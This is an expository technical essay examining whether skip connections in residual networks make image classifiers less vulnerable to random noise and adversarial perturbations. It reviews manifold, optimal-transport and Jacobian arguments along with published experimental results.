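# Do residual connections make neural networks less vulnerable to small perturbations?

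## What exactly is claimed, and what would be a fair test?

A residual connection, or skip connection, adds the input of a small group of layers in a neural network, unchanged, to the group's output. It became popular in 2015 as a way to train very deep image classifiers, and nearly all large networks now have it, including the transformers that underlie language models. Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can alter the label that an image classifier assigns. Some researchers hold that skip connections make classifiers less vulnerable to such changes. Classifiers with skip connections remain easy to fool unless their makers take special measures, so the disagreement is about whether a network with skip connections is less vulnerable than the same network without them.

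### Plain and residual networks

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel in each colour as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which training adjusts, and then applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The output is the image's representation at that depth. In a plain network, a layer computes y = G(x), and the next layer receives only y. A residual block computes y = x + F(x), where F is the residual branch, usually two or three layers deep. With two layers, F(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x). If every weight in F is zero, the block outputs x unchanged, whereas a plain layer with zero weights outputs zero for every input.

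In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) designed this block to overcome what they called the degradation problem. Beyond a certain depth, adding layers to plain networks increased their error even on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. A 34-layer network could in principle match an 18-layer one if its extra layers passed their input through unchanged. Training evidently fails to find that solution when several nonlinear layers have to learn to reproduce their input. In a residual block, weights near zero are enough to pass the input through nearly unchanged. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's validation error from 27.94% to 28.54% but lowered the residual network's from 27.88% to 25.03%.

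He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients, the older explanation for trouble in deep networks, were the cause. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals to a standard mean and spread, and the gradients kept a healthy size. After training, they found that the layers' outputs were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks, so each residual block changes its input only a little. The argument about robustness depends heavily on this observation.

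*Transforming Rank* (2026) uses the Jacobian to explain why skip connections help. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a very small change in a layer's input alters its output. Each plain layer responds weakly to some directions of change, and stacking layers compounds the loss until the whole network responds appreciably to only a few directions. The skip connection carries all directions through. This explains why training is easier, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect robustness, because a network that transmits more directions of change also transmits more of the changes we might want it to ignore.

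### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak form of the claim is that residual networks, as engineers ordinarily build and train them, withstand small perturbations better than plain networks do. That could be true for reasons other than skip connections. For example, *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) compares how three architectures handle noise in their computations. ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, was significantly more robust, while VGG-11, an 11-layer plain network, did poorly. The paper says ResNet-18's advantage is "likely due to" its skip connections. The results support the weak claim, but they can't establish that skip connections caused the difference, because the networks also differ in other ways, including depth.

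Even the weak claim needs a stated perturbation size and measure. *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics* (2021) compares a small residual network with a plain, fully connected one under uniform random noise on the input. Below a maximum amplitude of 0.1, the plain network suppressed the noise better. The paper concludes in favour of residual networks because the residual network began to misclassify only at amplitudes above 0.5. A reader who cared only about very small noise could draw the opposite conclusion.

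The strong form of the claim is that the skip connection itself makes the network robust, because it keeps representations near the data manifold. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If a camera photographs a mug on a turntable through a full turn, the photographs trace a closed loop in that space. The loop is a one-dimensional manifold, because the angle of the table is enough to fix a position on it. Turning the mug slightly moves the photograph along the loop, while adding grain to the picture moves it off the loop. Variation in the lighting, the distance and the shape of the mug turns the loop into a surface with more dimensions, though still far fewer than 3,072. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural data in general lie near such a surface.

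The argument is that a residual block adds only a modest F(x) to x, so the representation moves in short steps and stays close to the manifold, or to a short path from it. A perturbation that pushes the input off the manifold therefore has little chance to grow. Gai and Zhang (2021) give the most developed version of this argument in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*. They use optimal transport theory to argue that images move through a residual network along nearly straight lines that stay apart, and they present this as "a possible geometric mechanism" for robustness.

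The strong claim includes both a cause and a mechanism, and the cause could be real even if the mechanism is wrong. Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, show that simplified residual networks are equivalent to simplified plain networks of equal size that start training from different weights. On this account, skip connections could make a network more robust just by changing where training starts, and therefore where it ends, regardless of the shape of the data. The manifold version makes the narrower prediction that removing the skip connections should reduce robustness, mainly to perturbations that move inputs off the manifold.

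### Four kinds of small perturbation

The simplest kind of perturbation is random input noise, where an experimenter adds an independent random number to every pixel. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the network err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described adversarial perturbations and compared them with random noise on handwritten digits. For a plain network with two hidden layers, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, caused an error on every training image. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images.

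A short calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why adversarial perturbations have a larger effect than random ones. Suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who can change each value by ε can increase the sum by ε·m·n by moving each value in the direction of its weight's sign. Random changes mostly cancel, and their expected effect is zero. If all the weights have the same size and each value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical effect is only ε·m·√n. With 3,072 pixel values, the attacker therefore changes the sum about 55 times as much as random changes typically do. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) reports a similar difference inside trained residual networks, where adversarial perturbations jump in size towards the end of the network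 and random ones do not. A network's resistance to random noise is therefore poor evidence about its resistance to an attacker.

Common corruptions are changes that no attacker chooses, such as sensor noise, blur or compression artefacts. They overlap with random noise, but many of them alter neighbouring pixels together, and they are often large enough to see. The remaining kind of perturbation leaves the image unchanged and adds random noise to the network's weights or to the signals between its layers, as imprecise hardware does. Yu and Tomasi call a network's resistance to such noise "noise stability", and they found residual networks more stable than their plain counterparts. This result may not hold for perturbed images, because noise that enters at every layer can accumulate differently from a single disturbance at the input.

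### How researchers measure resistance to attack

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. For small colour images, the standard limit on an adversarial perturbation is 8/255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the cheapest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss L, the quantity that training tries to reduce, with respect to the image x, and takes one step of full size in the direction that increases the loss:

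x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the best possible step only if the loss behaves like a straight line over the whole distance ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids that assumption by taking many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one, and pulling the image back inside the permitted range whenever a step goes outside it. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the nearest point at which the label changes, and one uses random search and needs no gradient. An image survives AutoAttack only if all four fail.

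Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under an attack of a given type and size. The most common way to raise it is adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbed images and the attack runs again as the weights change. In the original experiment, on handwritten digits with a limit of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues found that this cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still misclassified at least 86.2% of the FGSM images. Any effect of skip connections may be small by comparison, so a fair test has to train the networks with and without them in the same way.

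### What a fair test must hold equal

Kaiming He and colleagues built nearly the right experiment, though for another purpose. Their plain and residual networks had the same depth, width and number of parameters, needed almost the same amount of computation, and both used batch normalisation. Matching these properties matters because each can affect robustness by itself. For example, every layer can stretch or shrink a perturbation, width alters a network's capacity, and normalisation rescales the perturbation along with the signal. Smaller design choices matter too. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made both plain and residual networks more robust just by enlarging the inputs of several standard networks or changing where the layers reduce the resolution. A VGG network and a ResNet differ in many such ways,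 so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of residual connections.

Training a plain and a residual network with the same settings can handicap one of them, so it is fairer to tune each separately and report the settings used for both. Gai and Zhang made plain networks by deleting the skip connections from residual ones and trained both on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They tried several strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With the penalty at 0.01, the plain network reached 44.1% accuracy on clean test images and the residual network 78.1%. At 0.001, the figures were 69.6% and 77.1%.

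However, tuning does not remove the gap in accuracy. In the same experiments, the plain network's best result was 69.6% and the residual network's was 79.7%. *ResNet* (2025) also reports higher validation accuracy for ResNet-18 with its skip connections than without them on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. This gap can be mistaken for a difference in robustness. Suppose an experimenter tests two networks on 1,000 images, and an attack makes exactly half of each network's correct answers wrong.

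| | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean images | 800 | 900 |
| Correct under attack | 400 | 450 |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 45% |
| Fall in accuracy | 40 points | 45 points |
| Correct answers overturned | 50% | 50% |

The residual network's robust accuracy is five points higher, but its accuracy also falls by five points more. Both differences come from the 100 additional images that it classified correctly at the start, since the attack succeeded on the same share of correctly classified images for both networks. That share, in the last row, is the better measure, but it is imperfect because the 100 additional images may be harder ones that a small perturbation can cause the network to misclassify. An experimenter can instead score only the images that both networks classify correctly, or find a pair with nearly equal clean accuracy. For example, the 18-layer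 networks of He and colleagues differed by 0.06 points on ImageNet, and one of Gai and Zhang's CIFAR-10 pairs reached 88.9% without skip connections and 88.5% with them. The five points of robust accuracy are a real benefit to an engineer who simply wants the network that gets the most attacked images right, but they are not evidence for the manifold mechanism.

The attack must also be strong enough for both networks. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed. If the loss of one network is nearly linear around an image and the loss of the other curves sharply, a single FGSM step will find most of the errors in the first network and miss many in the second, which then looks more robust than it is. Gai and Zhang's robustness test has this limitation. They compared a plain and a residual network on CIFAR-100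 under only Gaussian noise and FGSM, and the residual network's accuracy fell more slowly. A PGD attack run until further steps make no difference would be more convincing, and AutoAttack more convincing still. A simple way to check an attack is to raise the perturbation limit to 128/255, which allows any image to be turned into the same uniform grey. If a network still scores well above chance at that limit, the attack is not working.

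## Does the manifold argument go through?

The argument that skip connections make a network robust by keeping representations near the data manifold has four steps:

1. Natural images lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images.
2. The small perturbations that change a classifier's answer mostly push an image off that manifold.
3. Each residual block moves a representation only a short way, so an image travels through the network along a short, nearly straight path.
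4. A clean image and its perturbed copy therefore stay close together, and the network gives both the same label.

Researchers have separately tested the argument's statements about images, perturbations and paths, and each holds at least in part. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because two straight paths that start close together can end far apart.

### How close images lie to a manifold

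Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the flat subspace that captures the most variation in a dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) applied PCA to CIFAR-10, whose images each have 3,072 colour values. They found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the figures were 86 and 153.

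A curved surface can follow the data with fewer dimensions than a flat one. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) approximated such a surface with autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. They used 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10, and 3,584 for ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 colour values each. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they trained the autoencoder on only two classes, so a surface for the whole dataset might need more dimensions.

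These results support the manifold hypothesis, but "near" is used loosely here. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to colour values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. By that measure, CIFAR-10 photographs lay an average of 7.88 from their rebuilt versions, while off-manifold perturbations with an average length of 0.305 were enough to change the classifier's label. The photographs were therefore about 25 times as far from the approximate surface as from an adversarial example. Shamir and colleagues used the surface only to estimate which directions run along the manifold at each photograph, and that estimate could be sound even if the surface is slightly misplaced.

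### Perturbations that leave the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided this difficulty by making their own images. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random, so they knew the manifold exactly. After attacking classifiers with PGD, they searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial image, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. That point was almost always the original image, which means the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

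Their classifiers were small networks without skip connections, and characters on a blank background are an easy case because some background pixels have the same value in every image, so changing one of them moves the image off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues extended the test to photographs. They divided the length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of its projection onto the local manifold. On CIFAR-10 the average ratio was 5.59, which corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees from the manifold.

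However, a random perturbation is also nearly perpendicular to the manifold. If the manifold has k dimensions and the whole space has n, the expected ratio for a random perturbation is about √(n/k), because its length spreads evenly over all n directions. Shamir and colleagues also forced the PGD attack to stay either on or off the manifold. Attacks that stayed off it needed only 1% to 3% more distance than unrestricted attacks, while attacks that stayed on it needed several times as much.

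| Dataset | Whole perturbation ÷ part along the manifold | Same ratio for a random perturbation | Distance needed on the manifold ÷ distance needed without restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.70 |

The number of directions off the manifold, rather than a special weakness there, explains most of the last column. If a classifier's scores respond equally strongly to a change in any direction, an attacker restricted to k of the n directions needs √(n/k) times the distance, which is the figure in the column for random perturbations. The measured figures are close to it for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and well below it for MNIST. Per direction, these classifiers were therefore about as sensitive along the manifold as off it, or more so. Attacks leave the manifold mainly because far more directions lead off it than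 along it.

The ImageNet classifier in this experiment was ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. The figures imply that off-manifold perturbations with an average length of about 0.15 changed its label. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 colour values, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about a tenth of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The experiment shows that a network with skip connections can still be very vulnerable to off-manifold perturbations. It can't show whether the connections helped, because Shamir and colleagues did not test a plain network on the same photographs.

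Shamir and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to where training places the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. Training constrains the boundary only at the training images, so the boundary can lie close to the manifold and bend slightly to one side or the other to classify each image correctly. Shallow bends are enough if the classifier's scores change steeply off the manifold. In a ResNet-50 that they trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits their account, but the ratios in the table give little sign that scores change more steeply per direction off the manifold than along it.

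### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Even a network that completely removed the off-manifold part of every perturbation would still be vulnerable to attacks along the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found such attacks by changing the inputs of a generative model, a network that produces images from a short list of numbers. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. These adversarial examples were significantly harder to find than standard ones, and Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary mistakes on new data.

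*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar attack on residual networks. The table gives the share of test images the networks still classified correctly.

| Network and training | Clean images | Ordinary PGD | Attack through a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, standard | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
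| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Adversarial training against ordinary PGD gave little protection against the generative attack. But the generative attack limits only how much the list of numbers changes, and a small change there can produce a large change in the image. Some of these examples therefore fall outside the question of small perturbations.

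Xiao and colleagues removed this difficulty with another attack, which limits the length of the perturbation itself and confines it to chosen PCA directions. They attacked a Wide-ResNet-28, a 28-layer residual network with extra units in each layer, which classified 92.14% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy fell to 5.27% when the attack could use all 3,072 directions, to 12% when it could use only the 500 in which images vary most, and to 22% when it could use only the 500 in which they vary least. Some of the 500 high-variance directions probably lie off the true manifold, since 216 directions already hold 95% of the variance. Even so, the larger drop in these directions makes it doubtful that protection against off-manifold perturbations would be enough.

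Xiao and colleagues report the same pattern after adversarial training, but in the text they give an accuracy of 58.74% for the low-variance directions and 66.43% for the high-variance directions. As labelled, these figures show the opposite pattern, so the labels are probably swapped.

A perturbation can also be partly on and partly off the manifold. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a classifier can withstand nearly all perturbations that are only on or only off the manifold and still fail on every input when the two are combined. In the paper's example, the data fill a line segment of length 1 in a plane, and all points have the same correct label. The classifier gives that label to everything less than 1 above or below the segment, except at narrow notches, where the boundary comes much closer to the segment.

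Suppose 100 notches together cover 1% of the segment, the boundary inside them is at a height of 0.05, and the attacker can move a point by up to 0.1. Moving along the segment never changes the label, and moving straight up changes it only for the 1% of points beneath a notch. But the gaps between notches are less than 0.01 wide, so a slanted move of about 0.05 can take any point into a notch and change its label. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if perpendicular moves of a given small size fail everywhere, the classifier's total risk is at most its ordinary error plus its risk from moves of twice that size along the manifold. Protection off the manifold therefore has to be almost complete before it guarantees anything about perturbations in general.

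### Residual blocks as steps along a path

Gai and Zhang base their account of short, straight paths on the similarity between a residual block and a step of Euler's method, a standard way of computing motion. If a point x moves with velocity v(x, t), Euler's method approximates its path by repeatedly computing x + h·v, where h is a short interval of time. A residual block computes x + F(x), which has the same form with F(x) in place of h·v. A network of n blocks then covers one unit of time in n steps of length h = 1/n.

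They apply this idea to all the images at once. At any depth, the representations form a cloud of points, and the blocks carry this cloud from its first shape to one in which the classes are easy to separate. No image appears or disappears on the way, so the movement obeys the continuity equation, which also describes the flow of a fluid:

∂μ/∂t + ∇·(vμ) = 0

Here μ is the density of the cloud. Many different flows can carry the same first cloud to the same last one. The optimal transport flow pairs starting points with end points so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. In this flow, every point x moves in a straight line at constant speed to its destination T(x). This flow is the geodesic, or shortest path, in the title of Gai and Zhang's paper.

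The Benamou–Brenier formula identifies the optimal flow as the one with the least energy, meaning the squared speed averaged over all points and over time. For a network with n blocks, the energy is

E = n · Σᵢ (average of ‖Fᵢ(x)‖²)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and the sum runs over the blocks. Suppose that four blocks have to move a point a distance of 4. Four straight steps of length 1 give E = 4 · (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 16. A single step of length 4, with the other blocks doing nothing, gives 4 · 16 = 64. A detour made of four steps of length 2 also gives 64. The energy is lowest when the steps are equal and point the same way.

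Ordinary training does not include this energy in its objective, but Gai and Zhang argue that weight decay keeps it low indirectly. Take F(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x), and write ‖W‖² for the sum of the squared weights in W. Multiplying a vector by W makes it at most ‖W‖ times as long, and ReLU never makes it longer. Therefore

‖F(x)‖² ≤ ‖W₂‖² · ‖W₁‖² · ‖x‖² ≤ ¼ · (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)² · ‖x‖²

Weight decay penalises the sum ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖². If the weights and the representations stay within fixed limits during training, the energy is at most a constant times this penalty.

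A plain layer moves a point from x to ReLU(Wx), and the corresponding limit is

‖ReLU(Wx) − x‖² ≤ 2 · (‖W‖² + 1) · ‖x‖²

The extra 1 remains no matter how small the weights get, because a plain layer with zero weights still moves every point to the origin. Gai and Zhang conclude that weight decay controls the energy of a residual network more directly than that of a plain one.

This reasoning makes short paths plausible in a residual network, but it doesn't establish that training produces the optimal flow. Both inequalities give only upper limits, so plain networks could have a larger limit without having more energy. The Benamou–Brenier formula compares flows with the same first and last clouds, whereas training also changes the last cloud. Weight decay could therefore lower the energy by making the images move less, without bringing their route closer to the optimal one.

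Batch normalisation, which He and colleagues used in every residual branch, further weakens the link between small weights and small steps. Halving the weights that feed into a normalisation layer leaves the branch's output almost unchanged.

### The measured paths

Gai and Zhang test their account with two scores. The first, the line-shape score, measures how straight an image's path is. They rescale every step of the path to length 1, then divide the number of steps by the straight-line distance between the rescaled path's start and end. A straight path scores 1, and more crooked paths score higher. Ten steps at right angles to one another would score √10, or about 3.2.

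To calculate the optimal-transport score, Gai and Zhang find the pairing of starting points with end points that has the smallest total squared distance. The score is the share of images whose actual end point agrees with this pairing, so a score of 1 means complete agreement.

On MNIST, a residual network with five blocks came close to the ideal, with a line-shape score of 1.12 and an optimal-transport score of 0.96. The results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed. Gai and Zhang used two designs there, one with ten blocks of equal dimension and one with four stages of five blocks, where the dimension changes between stages. The theory covers only blocks of equal dimension, so they scored each stage of the second design separately and averaged the scores. The table gives their figures for the residual networks.

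| Weight decay | Ten blocks: test accuracy | Line-shape score | Optimal-transport score | Four stages: test accuracy | Line-shape score | Optimal-transport score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3% | 3.79 | 0.681 | 94.1% | 1.40 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 3.90 | 0.826 | 95.4% | 1.18 | 0.813 |
| 0.005 | 82.9% | 2.70 | 0.024 | 95.5% | 1.70 | 0.760 |
| 0.01 | 88.5% | 2.25 | 0.012 | 95.0% | 1.87 | 0.950 |

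The residual networks had much straighter paths than the plain ones. Without weight decay, the ten-layer plain network scored 20.2, which means an image ended only half a unit from its starting point after ten steps of length 1. In the four-stage design, the plain networks scored between 3.4 and 4.7. The plain networks' optimal-transport scores on CIFAR-10 were close to zero in both designs.

The effect of weight decay agrees less well with the theory. In the ten-block network, raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 made the paths straighter and increased test accuracy by 18 points, but the optimal-transport score fell from 0.826 to 0.012. The most accurate of these networks was therefore very far from optimal transport. In the four-stage network, the optimal-transport score was already 1 without weight decay, and the two strongest settings made the paths less straight. On CIFAR-100, the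 ten-block network's optimal-transport score also fell, from 0.963 at a weight decay of 0.0005 to 0.006 at 0.01.

Small residual branches could also explain a high optimal-transport score more simply. If every image moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, each end point is closer to its own starting point than to any other, so the actual pairing is automatically optimal. The score could then be 1 even if weight decay had not brought the network any closer to a geodesic.

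The line-shape score gives all steps the same length, which hides how uneven they are. On CIFAR-100 with a weight decay of 0.01, the first four of ten residual blocks accounted for 3.5% of the path's length and the last four for 85%. With a weight decay of 0.1, the last block accounted for 72%. An optimal flow has equal steps, so strong weight decay moved these networks away from it in this respect. Some steps are also long, contrary to the picture of small changes throughout.

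The comparison with plain networks is less informative than it looks, because the order of the units in a plain layer is arbitrary. If we shuffle one layer's units and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, the network gives the same output for every image, clean or perturbed, but its path through the layers changes, and so do both scores. A plain network's poor scores may therefore partly reflect the order of its units, which has no bearing on robustness. In a residual network, the order has to stay the same from block to block, because the skip connections add each unit's value to the same unit in the next representation.

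### Why separate paths can still spread apart

Gai and Zhang connect these paths to robustness through a theorem about the distance between them. Suppose two images start a distance a apart and end a distance b apart, and the network is an optimal transport map. If we compare the two images at the same point in time, they are never closer than

a·b / √(a² + b²)

The proof uses the fact that swapping two images' destinations can't reduce the total squared distance, so the angle between their separations at the start and at the end is at most 90°. If the images start a apart and end b apart, their squared distance at time t is therefore at least (1 − t)²a² + t²b², and the formula is the square root of this expression's minimum. For images that start 3 apart and end 4 apart, the lower bound is 3 · 4 / √(9 + 16) = 2.4, with the minimum at t = 0.36. Two images of different classes therefore don't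 pass through the same region, and Gai and Zhang infer that noise won't easily mix them up.

That inference needs an upper limit on how far the noise moves a path, but the theorem only sets a lower limit on the distance between any two images. Suppose a clean image and its perturbed copy start 0.1 apart and end 4 apart. The theorem requires them to stay at least 0.1 · 4 / √(0.01 + 16) apart, which is just under 0.1. They satisfy this condition even though the perturbation has grown by a factor of 40.

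Optimal transport itself also allows growth by a factor of 40. The map T(x) = 40x is an example. If we reassign the destinations so that xᵢ goes to 40xⱼ, the total squared distance depends on the pairing only through the term −80 · Σ xᵢ·xⱼ. The sum Σ xᵢ·xⱼ is largest when every point is paired with itself, so the original pairing has the smallest total squared distance. Every path under this map is a straight line, and both of Gai and Zhang's scores would be a perfect 1, even though every perturbation grows by a factor of 40.

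Gai and Zhang note that under suitable assumptions optimal transport maps are locally Lipschitz, so the distance between nearby points grows by at most a fixed factor. Their later OTAD model enforces such a limit. But this limit only protects against small perturbations if the factor is small. For example, the map T(x) = 40x has a Lipschitz constant of 40, and it makes every perturbation 40 times larger.

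The theorem also doesn't cover images off the manifold, and there is evidence that adversarial perturbations move images there. It applies to pairs of points from the cloud that the network transports, and an image off the manifold isn't in that cloud. Even a network that transported all natural images optimally could send such an image anywhere. In addition, Gai and Zhang's networks use a plain layer to convert the image into the representation where the measured path begins, and this layer can enlarge a perturbation before the first residual block. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether clean and perturbed images stay together. That has to be measured, as Gai and Zhang did in their test with noise.

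### A case in two dimensions

An example with far simpler layers than a real network has illustrates how a residual network can keep an input near its starting point without bringing it back to the manifold. Suppose that all training data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane and that a perturbation moves an input vertically. A plain layer multiplies the horizontal coordinate by one weight and the vertical coordinate by another, w. A residual block adds the layer's input to its output, so it multiplies the vertical coordinate by 1 + w.

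The vertical coordinate of every training example is zero, so w has no effect on the training loss, and only weight decay changes w. If w starts at 0.5 and weight decay multiplies it by 0.999 at each training step, w is about 0.0034 after 5,000 steps.

| | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical gain of one layer or block before training | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Vertical gain after 5,000 steps | 0.0034 | 1.0034 |
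| What remains of a vertical perturbation of 0.1 after ten trained layers or blocks | practically 0 | 0.103 |

Weight decay pulls the plain layer's gain towards 0 and the residual block's gain towards 1, so the plain network moves the perturbed input back to the axis where the data lie, while the residual network leaves it almost exactly where the attacker put it. In this example, residual blocks preserve the perturbation because they tend to make small changes.

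This doesn't mean that plain networks are generally more robust. The final layer, which turns the representation into a label, also has a weight for the vertical coordinate, and weight decay shrinks it. If that weight reaches zero, the remaining perturbation doesn't affect the label. The residual network depends entirely on this last weight, while every layer of the plain network reduces the perturbation. The residual blocks might also stretch the horizontal direction, which carries the information about the label. If each block multiplied the horizontal coordinate by 1.3, ten blocks would enlarge it about 14 times, making the perturbation much smaller in comparison.

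Melamed and colleagues prove results that correspond to the plain half of this example, for ReLU networks in any number of dimensions. Their networks have one layer of m hidden units and a single output whose sign gives the label, and training adjusts only the hidden units' weights. The data lie in a subspace of a d-dimensional space, which leaves ℓ directions perpendicular to the subspace. As in the example, the data have no component in these directions, so training without weight decay leaves the weights' components in these directions at their random starting values.

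These leftover random weights make the network sensitive to off-manifold perturbations. If k of the hidden units are active for an input, then with high probability the gradient of the output in the perpendicular directions has a length of at least √(kℓ / 2md). For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input dimensions, a data subspace of 216 dimensions and half of the units active, this bound is 0.48. Moving the input in the worst perpendicular direction therefore initially changes the output by at least about half a unit per unit of distance. A step of length 1 is small compared with the whole input, which has a length of about 55 if each colour value has a size of about 1.

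Melamed and colleagues also prove that small perturbations can change the label, and that one perpendicular direction works for every input in the subspace. This result requires far more perpendicular directions than hidden units. With the same CIFAR-10 dimensions, that allows only about eight hidden units. They describe this requirement as a technical limitation of the proof, and their experiments with deeper networks show similar behaviour.

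Smaller starting weights and weight decay both reduce the sensitivity. Melamed and colleagues show that the perpendicular gradient shrinks in proportion to the starting weights. If those weights have a typical size of 1/(d√2) instead of the usual 1/√d, the gradient for 3,072 dimensions is at most 0.018. Weight decay shrinks the perpendicular gradient during training, just as it shrinks w in the example. After T steps with learning rate η and decay strength λ, it has multiplied that gradient by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights with PGD on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Attacks off the subspace then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within it were almost unaffected.

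None of these theorems covers skip connections, and the proposed remedies would work differently with them. Smaller weights bring F(x) closer to zero, but the skip connection still passes the perturbation on unchanged. To reduce an off-manifold perturbation, the residual branch has to subtract part of it, which requires a negative w in the two-dimensional example. With w = −0.2, each block multiplies the vertical coordinate by 0.8, and ten blocks reduce the perturbation to 11% of its original size.

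Training on clean data on the axis can't make w negative, and weight decay would pull a negative w back towards zero. Training on noisy or adversarial examples could make w negative, because their vertical component makes the loss depend on w. Real images also never lie exactly in a flat subspace, so ordinary training may produce some of this contraction too. How much depends on how trained blocks stretch and shrink small changes, which can't be inferred from the straightness of an image's path.

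## How does a small perturbation grow from layer to layer?

We can use the Jacobian to follow a small perturbation through a network without assuming anything about a manifold. Suppose a plain layer G receives x + u instead of x, where u is a small perturbation. Its output then changes by about Ju, where J is the Jacobian of G at x. In a residual block, the skip connection also carries u, so the output changes by about u + Ju, or (I + J)u, where J is now the Jacobian of the residual branch F at x and I is the identity matrix.

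Over several layers, the matrices multiply. Two plain layers turn u into J₂J₁u. Two residual blocks turn it into

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)u = u + J₁u + J₂u + J₂J₁u

In a two-layer residual network, the perturbation reaches the output by four routes, one of which skips both layers and leaves it unchanged. In the plain network, it must pass through both layers, so either layer can remove it.

### The worst case

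A plain layer with Lipschitz constant L can increase the distance between an input and its perturbed copy by a factor of at most L, so N such layers can increase it by a factor of at most Lᴺ. If the residual branch of a block has the constant L, the block can increase the distance by a factor of at most 1 + L, because the skip connection adds the block's input to the branch's output. The limit for N blocks is therefore (1 + L)ᴺ.

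*Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) proves that when L is below 1, there is also a limit on how much a residual block can shrink a perturbation. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the branch's outputs for them differ by at most Ld. The branch can cancel at most that much of the separation, so the block's outputs are at least (1 − L)d apart. After N blocks, at least (1 − L)ᴺ of the original distance remains.

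The table works this out for 50 layers or blocks.

| | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks, branch constant 0.02 | 0.36 | 2.69 |
| Plain layers, constant 0.02 | 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁵ |
| Plain layers, constant 1.02 | 0 | 2.69 |

The network in the second row suppresses perturbations almost completely, but it gives practically the same output for every image, so it can't classify anything. A plain layer has to carry the whole signal, while a residual branch only has to supply a change to it, so the third row is a fairer comparison. There, each plain layer can stretch distances as much as a whole residual block can. The upper limits are then equal, and the skip connection changes only the lower one. A plain layer can remove a perturbation completely, but each of these residual blocks can remove at most 2% of it.

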